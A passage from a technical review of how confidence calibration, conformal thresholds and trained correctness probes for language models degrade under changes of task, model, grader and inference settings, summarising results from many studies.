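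The scores also depend on the rule for judging whether two answers are equivalent. Suppose a model is asked ten times when the Titanic sank, and it outputs "1912" six times and "April 1912" four times. Kuhn and colleagues group answers only if each implies the other. "April 1912" implies "1912" but not the reverse, so on a strict reading these are two groups. The answer "1912" then has a self-consistency of 0.6, and the semantic entropy is 0.67. A looser rule merges the groups, which raises the self-consistency to 1 and lowers the entropy to 0. Replacing the model that groups the answers can therefore change the scores even if the prompts and sampled answers stay the same.

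### An audit of temperature and quantisation

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested the effect of changing only the settings. They ran eight small language models on four tasks with fixed answer options, in 12 configurations that combined four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) with three levels of quantisation (16, 8 and 4 bits). Quantisation saves memory by storing a network's numbers with fewer bits.

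The study used conformal prediction with a target coverage of 90%. In its simplest form, the method sets a threshold that the model's probability for the correct option reaches on about 90% of calibration questions. In deployment, it returns every option that reaches the threshold. Lowering the temperature after calibration can push the correct option below the threshold. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the third is correct, and the threshold is 0.15. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the correct option drops out of the set.

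In the main experiment, Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed deployment at 4 bits and t = 0.5. They set the threshold in that configuration (matched) and in each of the other 11 (mismatched). The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models.

| Task | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
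| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, coverage fell because the sets shrank, from an average of 7.1 options with matched settings to 4.0 with mismatched ones and 2.6 in the worst case. The worst-case sets missed the correct option almost half of the time, although smaller sets look more informative. The matched result is also less impressive than its coverage suggests, because the sets contained about seven options and MMLU-Pro questions have at most ten.

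The effect of a mismatch varied by model. On DBPedia-14, average coverage under mismatch was 0.946 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is above the target, but 0.795 for Qwen2.5-3B. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that predicted how bad a mismatch would be.

They conclude that temperature and quantisation can each cause the problem alone, but the evidence for temperature is stronger. To study quantisation, they fixed the deployment temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three quantisation levels, which gave a mismatched coverage of 0.648 on MMLU-Pro. But by their definition, the mismatched thresholds include those set at other temperatures, so this figure does not isolate the effect of quantisation.

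An operator can set a threshold for each of the 12 configurations and use the most permissive one. This restored coverage for nearly every model and task, and on MMLU-Pro the prediction sets grew only from 7.1 to 7.5 options. The method protects only against configurations the operator has thought of in advance.

Doula and Mühlhäuser chose tasks with fixed options so that the candidate answers would be the same in every configuration. Their results therefore reflect only the change in scores. In open-ended generation, a new temperature also changes which answers the model writes. The audit measured coverage rather than ECE, but the same changes are likely to harm a calibrator too, because it relies on the old relation between score and correctness, just as the threshold does.

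### Labels that depend on the grader

A multiple-choice answer is correct if the letter matches. For free text, the label comes from a rule or another model, and it can be wrong. Write Ỹ for the recorded label, α(x) for the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and β(x) for the chance that it rejects a correct one. Then

$$P(\tilde Y=1\mid X=x)=r(x)\,\big(1-\beta(x)\big)+\big(1-r(x)\big)\,\alpha(x).$$

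A calibrator fitted on recorded labels estimates this quantity instead of r. Suppose answers with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time in two subjects. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 5% of the correct answers in the first subject and 25% in the second, so the recorded accuracies are 76% and 60%. A calibrator fitted on the first subject would give these answers a confidence of 76% in both subjects. Measured against the recorded labels, that would seem 16 points too high in the second subject, but it is actually 4 points too low in both.

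Grading errors do vary this much. Kapoor and colleagues removed the answer options from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and had people grade LLaMA-2-13B's free-form answers in five subjects. They compared the resulting accuracies with those from two model judges and from a substring rule, which accepts any answer containing the reference text. The table gives each method's difference from human grading in percentage points.

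| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Substring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |

GPT-4 was closest to the human graders overall but much worse than GPT-3.5 on philosophy, though newer judges may do better. These figures also understate the number of wrong labels, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out in the average.

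Overlap rules, which count shared words, can also mark a correct answer wrong because it is long. One common rule, ROUGE-L F1, compares the length of the longest word sequence shared by two texts with their combined length. If the reference is "KRAS G12C", the answer "It targets KRAS G12C" scores 0.67. The longer answer "Sotorasib targets the KRAS G12C mutation found in some lung cancers" scores 0.31, which counts as wrong under the common threshold of 0.5.

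In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared seven grading methods against human labels for 450 answers. Model judges and a model trained to check whether one text supports another agreed best with the human labels. For several overlap and similarity rules, the best threshold depended on the task and the length of the answers. Many confidence scores also depend on length, which can make them look better than they are. Answer length used alone as a confidence score did about as well as the other scores under overlap rules, but ranked last under model judges. Santilli and colleagues still recommend checking a judge against human labels on every new task.

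If the grader stays the same and its errors depend only on X, a new mix of inputs causes covariate shift in the recorded labels as well. But graders also use a reference answer, which is not part of X. The references for a new subject may list fewer accepted spellings, or the hospital may use a different judge for that subject. The same answer to the same question can then get a different label, which is conditional shift in the recorded labels even though the answer's correctness has not changed.

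Changing only the rule for marking answers correct can have a large effect on measured accuracy. In Kim and Kang's experiments, accuracy was 49.3% when an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference or was contained in it, but 38.7% when the same answers had to match the reference exactly. A calibrator whose confidence was right on average under the looser rule would overstate accuracy by 10.6 percentage points under exact matching. The rule also affects confidence estimators that learn from these labels.

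### Measuring calibration for free text

The usual calibration measures apply once sampled answers are grouped and graded. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define Sem-ECE, a version of ECE, in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They group sampled answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, using a language model as the judge, and take the most common group as the model's answer. That group's share of the samples is the confidence, which they compare with whether the answer is correct.

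The most common answer's share of the samples overestimates its probability, on average, if the same samples both select the answer and measure its share. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. The more common one averages a share of 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in fifty, although its true probability is 0.5. A calibrator fitted with fifty samples per question and then used with ten, to save money, would therefore get inflated scores on questions like this one. Wang and colleagues propose a second estimator, which selects the answer with one half of the samples and measures its share in the other half. This removes the inflation, but it can underestimate the probability of the most probable answer, because the first half sometimes selects a less probable one.

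The tests covered five commercial models and three sets of open questions, with 50 samples per question. Held-out agreement had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than simple agreement in all 15 combinations of model and question set, and a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, GPT-5.4 was right 10.1% of the time, and its ECE was 0.680 for stated confidence and 0.452 for held-out agreement. One exception was Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It was right 48.2% of the time, but its average agreement was 0.835, and its stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.203 against 0.345).

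A lower ECE does not show that an estimator measures agreement more accurately. Wang and colleagues identify questions, with two leading answers moderately close in probability, where the held-out version's ECE is lower but further from the value that unlimited samples would give. Sem-ECE is also defined for a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, so a value measured at one temperature does not describe the model at another.

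Long answers can be partly correct. A summary of a patient's treatment might get the drug right and the dose wrong, and a single probability of being correct does not fit such a case well. Huang and colleagues instead give each answer a grade, such as 0 to 5, and have the model express a probability for each grade. Their measure, ECE-M, computes a calibration error for each grade s and averages these errors by how often each grade occurs:

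$$\text{ECE-M}=\sum_{s}P(Y=s)\,\text{ECE}(s).$$

Huang and colleagues obtained the probabilities in two ways. One method compares an answer with other sampled answers and records how similar each pair is, and the other has the model grade its own answer several times. Averaged over five models, comparison had a lower calibration error (ECE-M) on ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, at 18.3% against 29.0% for self-grading. On news summaries, self-grading had the lower error, at 15.2% against 64.5% for comparison. They suggest that agreement is harder to judge when an answer contains fewer checkable facts. If so, moving from factual questions to summaries could make comparison much less reliable.

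As with ordinary ECE, a method can do relatively well on ECE-M even if its confidence scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. On ASQA, a baseline that put almost all its confidence on the lowest grade had an ECE-M of 28.2%, about as good as self-grading, although its scores had almost no correlation with the actual grades. Huang and colleagues therefore also report this correlation. Another approach splits a long answer into separate claims and judges each one.

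### Is the problem worse than with multiple choice?

A distribution shift can affect a calibrator in more ways when answers are free text than when they are fixed options, but calibration error does not necessarily grow more as a result. The best way to find out is to compare the two formats on the same questions.

Accuracy can differ between multiple-choice and free-form answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 news questions, with and without answer options. Accuracy was lower without options, by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22% for GPT-4o-mini. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found accuracy 9.2 points higher with options on matched MMLU questions, but no significant difference on questions about facts related to AI. A calibrator fitted on multiple-choice answers would overestimate accuracy on free-form answers unless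 the confidence scores fell along with accuracy, and neither result shows whether they do.

Kapoor and colleagues tested models on MMLU questions with and without the answer options. When the options were given, the probability of the chosen letter ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, and more capable models did this better. In the open-ended version, perplexity, a length-normalised measure based on token probabilities, generally did not predict correctness, and more capable models showed no similar improvement. This is good evidence that token probabilities are less useful for free text, but the comparison concerns ranking rather than calibration and uses a different score in each format.

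They also trained confidence estimators on one format and tested them on the other. Transfer from multiple choice to free text was harder than the reverse. A probe did not transfer well in that direction, but an estimator that also adjusted the model's weights did, and it even outperformed a probe trained directly on free text. The difficulty therefore depends partly on the estimator.

Much of the apparent effect of answer format in Kim and Kang's results probably comes from the prompts. Going from the bare question to the full prompt changed the ECE of the token score by an average of 0.287 with free text, compared with 0.071 with multiple choice on the two question sets they ran in both formats. But their multiple-choice baseline already told the model to give only a letter. A fairer baseline for free text is the prompt that asks for only a short answer, and the change from there was 0.113.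 The changes in AUROC were 0.050 for free text and 0.043 for multiple choice. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, also had large changes with multiple choice, of 0.343 on science questions and 0.148 on MMLU.

Models can be more overconfident on multiple-choice questions than in free text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found models overconfident on multiple-choice questions and somewhat underconfident on short-answer ones, though the difference may be due to the questions as well as the format.

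A direct test would put the same questions to a model in both formats, fit a calibrator for each, apply the same change of topics to both, and compare how much the ECE rises. None of these studies did that, so they don't directly measure the difference. A larger rise for free text is plausible because the answers, scores and labels can all change.

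## What happens when a calibrator is moved to another task or model

A hospital with no labelled answers of its own might use a calibrator fitted on other questions, or keep the one it used with an older model. Researchers have tested this by fitting a calibrator on one set of answers, applying it unchanged to another, and checking the result against labels that a real deployment would lack.

### Between easy and hard mathematics

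Ma and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and the harder GSMHard. Their confidence score was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. The table shows the ECE before and after isotonic regression for two models, each with calibrators fitted on its own answers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
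| Accuracy | 0.824 | 0.350 | 0.938 | 0.701 |
| ECE, no calibrator | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.062 | 0.298 |
| ECE, calibrator from GSM8K | 0.056 | 0.413 | 0.019 | 0.264 |
| ECE, calibrator from GSMHard | 0.355 | 0.064 | 0.304 | 0.077 |

Applying Llama's GSM8K calibrator to GSMHard lowers the ECE by 0.209 relative to the raw scores, while applying its GSMHard calibrator to GSM8K raises it by 0.189. Ma and colleagues call this transfer strongly asymmetric, but most of the asymmetry comes from the raw scores, which were so overconfident on GSMHard that even a badly wrong calibrator improved on them. The ECE after transfer is large in both cases, at 0.413 on GSMHard and 0.355 on GSM8K.

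The accuracies explain the size of the error. If a model is overconfident at every score, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Llama's average confidence was about 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.97 on GSMHard, a drop of 2 points, while its accuracy fell by 47 points. A calibrator fitted on GSM8K gives an average confidence of about 0.82 on that dataset. It receives nearly the same scores on GSMHard, where only 35% of answers are correct. A calibrator fitted on GSMHard is instead underconfident on GSM8K.

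This is the error derived earlier, in which answers with the same score are correct much less often on GSMHard. The density ratio doesn't help here because the two question sets have no inputs in common. Lack of data is probably not the cause, since the calibration sets had 7,473 and 919 examples and each calibrator worked well on its own set.

Thresholds show the same pattern. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a threshold for language-model judges that compare two answers, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted judgements. Thresholds set on the easier RewardBench gave error rates of up to 20% on harder sets. Thresholds set on the harder sets gave error rates of only 3.5% to 6.7% on RewardBench, so they were stricter than necessary. Thresholds moved between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are similar in difficulty, met the target.

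A calibrator can still work on new data if they are similar enough to the data it was fitted on. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts judges' scores into chatbot ratings and reuses a fitted parameter on two other collections of human preferences. The average rating error rose only from 23.0 to 23.9 points on one and from 32.0 to 32.3 on the other. These averages cover five judges and exclude the Qwen judges, for which the method had failed.

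### From one model to another

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, ECE rose most with isotonic regression when the model changed but the questions stayed the same. With the calibrator fitted on Qwen3-4B's GSM8K answers, Llama's ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.166 to 0.624. Difficulty can't explain this increase, since the two models' accuracies are only 11 points apart.

The likely cause is that the same score means different things for the two models. Qwen's scores on GSM8K were almost all close to 1.00, so a score of 0.99 was unusually low for Qwen but typical for Llama. The calibrator had learned what such scores meant from a few doubtful Qwen answers, and it applied that to nearly all of Llama's answers. This explanation fits the paper's reported ECE of 0.624 and Brier score of 0.534, which match the values that an output of 0.20 for every answer would give.

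Temperature scaling did even worse on this move, with an ECE of 0.824. This equals Llama's accuracy, which means that the calibrator gave nearly all answers a probability near zero. For this score, the temperature acts on the probabilities of the model's whole vocabulary, so a high value can push an answer's probability well below one half, as it can with image classifiers. Qwen's fitted temperature was 3.90, against 1.82 for Llama.

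On GSMHard, the same isotonic calibrator, fitted to Qwen's GSM8K answers, cut Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.150. Llama's accuracy there is 0.35, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.20 would produce the same ECE. The calibrator was no better suited to Llama on GSMHard than on GSM8K, but its output happened to be closer to Llama's accuracy. Moving a calibrator in the opposite direction, from Llama to Qwen on GSM8K, left the ECE almost unchanged.

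Shen found that the best temperature also varies widely between tasks for the same model. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B's best temperature was 0.97 on ARC (school science) and 8.94 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Applying the TruthfulQA temperature to ARC would lower a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.56, although the model answers 88% of ARC questions correctly. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, so it barely indicated which tasks were harder.

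Shen then tested how widely a temperature could be shared, using the 14 combinations of model and task that temperature scaling could handle. A single temperature for all 14 gave an average ECE of 0.157, one for each task gave 0.155, and one for each combination gave 0.072. Shen didn't fit a temperature for each model across both tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the model alone.

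### Eight judges and eight domains

Afrin and Shihab ran a much broader test with language-model judges. They took 40 items from each of eight domains: mathematics, exam questions, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes/no question, summaries, code and common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote one answer to each item. Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters received the question, a reference answer and Qwen's answer, and stated a number from 0 to 1 for how correct Qwen's answer was.

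For each judge, they fitted calibrators on 24 items from one domain and tested them on 24 items from another. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains make 448 transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which calibration worsened the Brier score. Beta calibration, also in the table, fits a curve with three parameters.

| Calibrator | Average Brier score | ECE | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
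| None | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 0.267 | 0.281 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on the seven other domains | 0.251 | 0.271 | 0.17 |
| Platt scaling | 0.362 | 0.371 | 0.34 |
| Beta calibration | 0.368 | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.336 | 0.349 | 0.33 |

On average, all five calibrators improved on the raw scores, but the raw scores were very poor, and even the best calibrator did slightly worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. A calibrator with a low harm rate here seldom made bad scores worse, but its probabilities could still be poor.

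Temperature scaling probably did less harm because it can only pull high scores down towards 0.5, whereas Platt scaling can push them close to 0. Suppose a judge gives high scores to all 24 calibration answers, but only one is correct. Platt scaling can then output about 0.04 for every answer, which is right for that domain. But if 80% of answers in the next domain are correct, an output of 0.04 gives a Brier score of 0.74, compared with 0.25 for an output of 0.5.

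Such cases were common. Afrin and Shihab attribute the nearly flat Platt curves mentioned earlier to calibration sets in which almost all or almost none of the answers were correct. Isotonic regression and beta calibration can also copy the old domain's average accuracy, and their harm rates were about the same as Platt scaling's. A calibrator's number of parameters seems to matter less than whether it can copy that average.

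With 24 items, a measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so the result of any single transfer is unreliable. The 448 transfers also reuse the same eight judges and eight domains. Allowing for this reuse, the 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.02 to 0.26 for temperature scaling and 0.18 to 0.48 for Platt scaling. Platt scaling's average improvement could also be zero.

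The labels are weak in two of the eight domains, summaries and misconception questions, where a small language model graded the borderline cases. A strict word-overlap rule matched only 32.5% of the summary labels. Some of the apparent shift may therefore come from the grading. Three of the domains also have fixed answers (a letter, or yes or no), so many transfers change the answer format as well as the domain.

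The ranking of the calibrators was more stable than the individual numbers. When Llama-3.2-1B wrote the answers instead, harm rates were 0.08 for temperature scaling, 0.24 for Platt scaling and 0.22 for isotonic regression. Across ten random splits of the original data, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.125 to 0.168, and Platt scaling lowered it by 0.019 to 0.060. However, both generators are very small, and a stronger one would make different mistakes, which judges might find harder to spot.

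### Flexible and rigid calibrators

The shift term in Platt scaling makes it risky on a new task but very useful on the task it was fitted to. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted calibrators for stated confidence on half of a question set and tested them on the other half. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, which has factual questions with free-form answers, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.008. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-3B on NQ-Open, another open question set (0.304 with temperature scaling and 0.016 with Platt scaling). On multiple-choice MMLU questions, where Llama's raw ECE was only 0.176, the two methods did about equally well.

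An operator who expects only familiar questions therefore gives up a lot by choosing temperature scaling. Afrin and Shihab's results favour it for an operator who expects large changes and has few labels, but those results don't show that a rigid calibrator is safer in general. Ma and colleagues had hundreds or thousands of labels, and isotonic regression had a clearly lower ECE than temperature scaling in five of their eight transfers. In the transfer from GSM8K to GSMHard with Llama, for example, its ECE was 0.413, compared with 0.539 for temperature scaling.

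Two differences between the studies probably explain this. First, a flexible calibrator fits noise when it has only 24 labels, which is much less of a problem with 919 or more. Second, temperature scaling has no floor of one half in Ma and colleagues' experiment, because it acts on the whole vocabulary.

A more flexible calibrator does not solve the problem either, but data from the new setting can help, even without labels. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested calibrators for two 3-billion-parameter models across changes in difficulty, task and subject. It compared four transferred calibrators (isotonic regression, Platt scaling, beta calibration and a flexible curve that could fall as well as rise) with an isotonic calibrator fitted to another model's predictions on unlabelled prompts from the new setting. The calibrator fitted on the new prompts had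 the lowest average squared error of the five in all six settings, 4.9% to 16.4% below that of the transferred isotonic calibrator.

### When the raw scores are already good

A transferred calibrator was more likely to worsen results for better judges. Afrin and Shihab repeated the test with four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters and with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Judges | Brier score, raw | Brier score, transferred Platt scaling |
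|---|---|---|
| Eight original judges | 0.414 | 0.362 |
| Four newer judges | 0.299 | 0.317 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 |

For the four newer judges, the harm rate was 0.55. The better judges still had better scores after calibration, but their raw scores left less to correct, and the calibrator carried over the accuracy of the domain it was fitted on. Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities beat a constant 0.5 before calibration but not after. This result comes from one judge and 56 transfers, and Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive.

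Frontier models can still benefit from Platt scaling when it is fitted on labels from the target domain. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), fitting Platt scaling separately within each domain lowered the Brier scores of four models by 0.077 to 0.102. Claude Opus 5, one of the four, had a Brier score of 0.200 after scaling.

Some evidence suggests that calibrators using more features transfer better. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) used many features of each run by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o agents, and its calibrators often transferred reasonably well, especially between question-answering sets with similar reasoning. But none of these studies transferred a one-dimensional calibrator for a frontier model's confidence in its own free-form answers, so how much calibration such a model would lose is unknown. A newer model might lose little if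 its raw scores already track difficulty, but then it would also gain little from the calibrator.

### The cost in decisions

A better Brier score does not guarantee better decisions. Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, which carried a penalty of 0.5. When they fitted Platt scaling on all domains except the one in use, many scores fell below the threshold. The share of accepted answers dropped from 0.74 to 0.37, and the expected penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

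The size of that increase is hard to interpret. If each wrong acceptance added 1 to the total, the total at that acceptance rate could not exceed 0.685 even with every accepted answer wrong (0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37). The calculation must therefore penalize errors more heavily or include some other penalty. The fall in acceptance shows that the old threshold no longer selected the same answers, even though the calibrator had barely changed their order.

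Reusing a threshold can also let through too many errors. Shen chose thresholds on ARC to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, then used them on TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature for each task cut the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the share of questions it answered fell from 99.4% to 34.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B the excess stayed near 30 points, because its stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

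Isotonic regression gives many answers the same confidence value, so a tiny change in that value can reverse thousands of decisions. In one of Dey and colleagues' tests, the penalty for a review was a tenth of the penalty for a wrong answer, which again gives a threshold of 0.90. After they refitted a Qwen model's calibrator for harder mathematics problems, the calibrator's highest output fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

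## Whether trained confidence estimators carry over to new domains

The calibrators in the previous section adjusted a single confidence number and mostly preserved the ranking of the answers. Another approach learns the score itself from labelled answers, using many features of the question, the answer or the network's hidden states. A learned score can pick up signs of error that a stated number misses. But in a new domain, both its ranking and its calibration can get worse, and poor ranking is harder to fix than poor calibration.

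### How an estimator learns the wrong thing

Suppose a probe uses two features of the hidden state. One of them, recall, is higher for correct answers in every domain. The other, brevity, is higher for short answers, which happen to be correct more often in the training data. Half of the answers are correct. Each feature averages 0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for incorrect ones, and varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible probe is then

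$$S=\sigma(\text{recall}+\text{brevity}),$$

and it is perfectly calibrated. The table shows how this probe does on new data where recall works as before but brevity may not.

| Brevity in the new data | AUROC | Accuracy of answers scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.84 | 90% |
| Unrelated to correctness | 0.69 | 75% |
| Averages −1 for correct answers, +1 for incorrect ones | 0.31 | 25% |

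If brevity is unrelated to correctness in the new data, temperature scaling with T = 2 restores calibration exactly, but AUROC stays at 0.69. A probe refitted to the new data would give brevity no weight and reach 0.76. If the relationship between brevity and correctness is reversed, the old probe ranks answers worse than chance, while a refitted probe would reach 0.94.

As with a one-dimensional calibrator, a new mix of questions and answers is enough to cause this.

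Auxiliary models, which read only text, run the same risk. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to read a question and another model's answer and predict the chance that the answer was correct. APRICOT, their method, groups similar training questions and uses the share of correct answers in each group as the training target. On Vicuna-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.09. Length-normalised token probability had a worse AUROC (0.79) but a better ECE (0.05).

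The auxiliary model performed fairly well even when it saw only the question. It therefore learned, in part, which kinds of question Vicuna tends to get wrong, and this knowledge may be useless for other topics or another model. These tests used the same dataset for training and testing, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that the method may be vulnerable to distribution shift.

### Probes at increasing distance from their training data

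Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with 1,800 examples, to measure how performance falls as the test data become less familiar. They tested the probes on three datasets with short answers and three with long ones, including news summaries.

They use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the least confident ones are discarded. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. Like AUROC, it measures only ranking. The table gives the PRR for Llama when a small network estimates confidence from middle-layer hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens.

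| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat the answer's probability only when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Of the 11 trained methods, only one beat the answer's probability on short answers from an unfamiliar dataset, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method used the probability as an input. On long answers, the probe could barely rank answers outside its training dataset, and the answer's probability was no better than chance.

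Besides similarity to the test data, the variety of the training data probably matters. For short answers, training on several datasets from a different task worked better than training on the same number of examples from one dataset of the same task. This was also true for Gemma (0.30 against 0.11).

Some design choices made little difference on familiar data but a large difference on other tasks, so a developer who tested only on familiar data could easily choose a probe that transfers poorly. In a smaller experiment, with results averaged over both models, probing the final layer instead of a middle one lowered the PRR from 0.58 to 0.52 on familiar data and from 0.25 to −0.05 on a different task. Using only the answer's last token instead of the average over all its tokens lowered the PRR from 0.58 to 0.57 on familiar data and from 0.25 to 0.09 on a different task.

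Stacey and colleagues also tried a combined score that relies less on the probe and more on the answer's probability the further the hidden state is from the training data. For Llama's short answers, it had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 to 0.61 elsewhere, and was never worse than the answer's probability alone. It did not work for long answers, where the answer's probability was no help.

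The sharp drop on long answers depends partly on how the researchers defined correctness. Their main labels came from AlignScore, a model that scores how consistent an answer is with a reference text. When a language-model judge provided the test labels instead, the same probe's leave-one-out PRR on long answers was 0.14 rather than 0.03.

Changing the training labels while keeping AlignScore for the test had an even larger effect. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers, a probe trained on AlignScore labels had a PRR of 0.39 on familiar data, while one trained on the judge's labels had −0.08. The questions were the same, but the judge's labels reflected a different standard for a good answer. On short answers, the choice of training labels made little difference (0.69 against 0.66). Transfer on long answers was better when the judge labelled both the training and test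 data, so some of the apparent failure to generalise reflects disagreement between graders.

### Training on several datasets

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper failure to transfer. The study trained linear probes on models' hidden states, using supplied correct and incorrect answers rather than answers the models wrote themselves. Across the eight models in the transfer test, probes trained on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.97 on that dataset, but an average of 0.39 to 0.66 on three others covering science, common sense and fact-checking.

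On HaluEval, a set of correct and invented answers, the probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47, below chance. A probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the hidden states separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly, but along a different direction. Reversing every score would turn an AUROC of 0.18 into 0.82, but knowing to do this would require labels from the new data. The shift was also large, since HaluEval's items included a passage of text and TruthfulQA's did not.

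Training on several datasets at once made probes transfer much better for some models. Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets and tested them on a held-out one. The average AUROC on the same three test sets rose from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B, from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B and from 0.65 to 0.80 for Llama-3.2-3B. A feature that is associated with correctness in one dataset and error in another is of little use to a joint probe, so training favours features that work in all of them. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. They were smaller than the other models and had not been trained to follow instructions, and either difference could explain the small gain.

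Stacey and colleagues' results support joint training for short answers, where leave-one-out training gave a PRR of 0.46, compared with 0.26 for training on a single dataset for the same task. Their results show no such benefit for long answers.

Changing the labels may also make it harder for a probe to rely on features such as length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added "True" or "False" after each generated answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Each answer type appears equally often with each word, so the added word is no more likely to be right after a short answer than after a long one, even if short answers are usually correct.

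The experiments compared this scheme with ordinary correct/incorrect labels by training probes on TriviaQA for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. On the smallest, Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary probe had a slightly higher AUROC on TriviaQA (0.769 against 0.759), but the new probe's was much higher on HaluEval (0.745 against 0.654) and on PopQA, which has questions about obscure entities (0.653 against 0.541). The new probe did better in five of the six transfer tests across the three models.

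Under this scheme, a probe could still learn a shortcut that combines answer length with the added word, such as that "True" is usually correct for short answers and "False" for long ones. The two kinds of probe also read the hidden state at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Both teams tested transfer to HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 in one study and 0.68 to 0.74 in the other. Bhandari and colleagues left out HaluEval's passages and let the models write their own answers, so their test data were much closer to their training data. Two studies can therefore use the same dataset and still test shifts of very different sizes.

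### A medical probe under three kinds of change

A new dataset usually changes the style, subject and difficulty of the questions at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these changes. They paired each of 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. Linear probes on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters then classified the statements as correct or wrong.

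On textbook-style questions, the average AUROC was 0.775. The table shows how far it fell after each change.

| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties not used in training | 0.03 |
| Another writing style | 0.10 |
| Another exam dataset, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Another exam dataset, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

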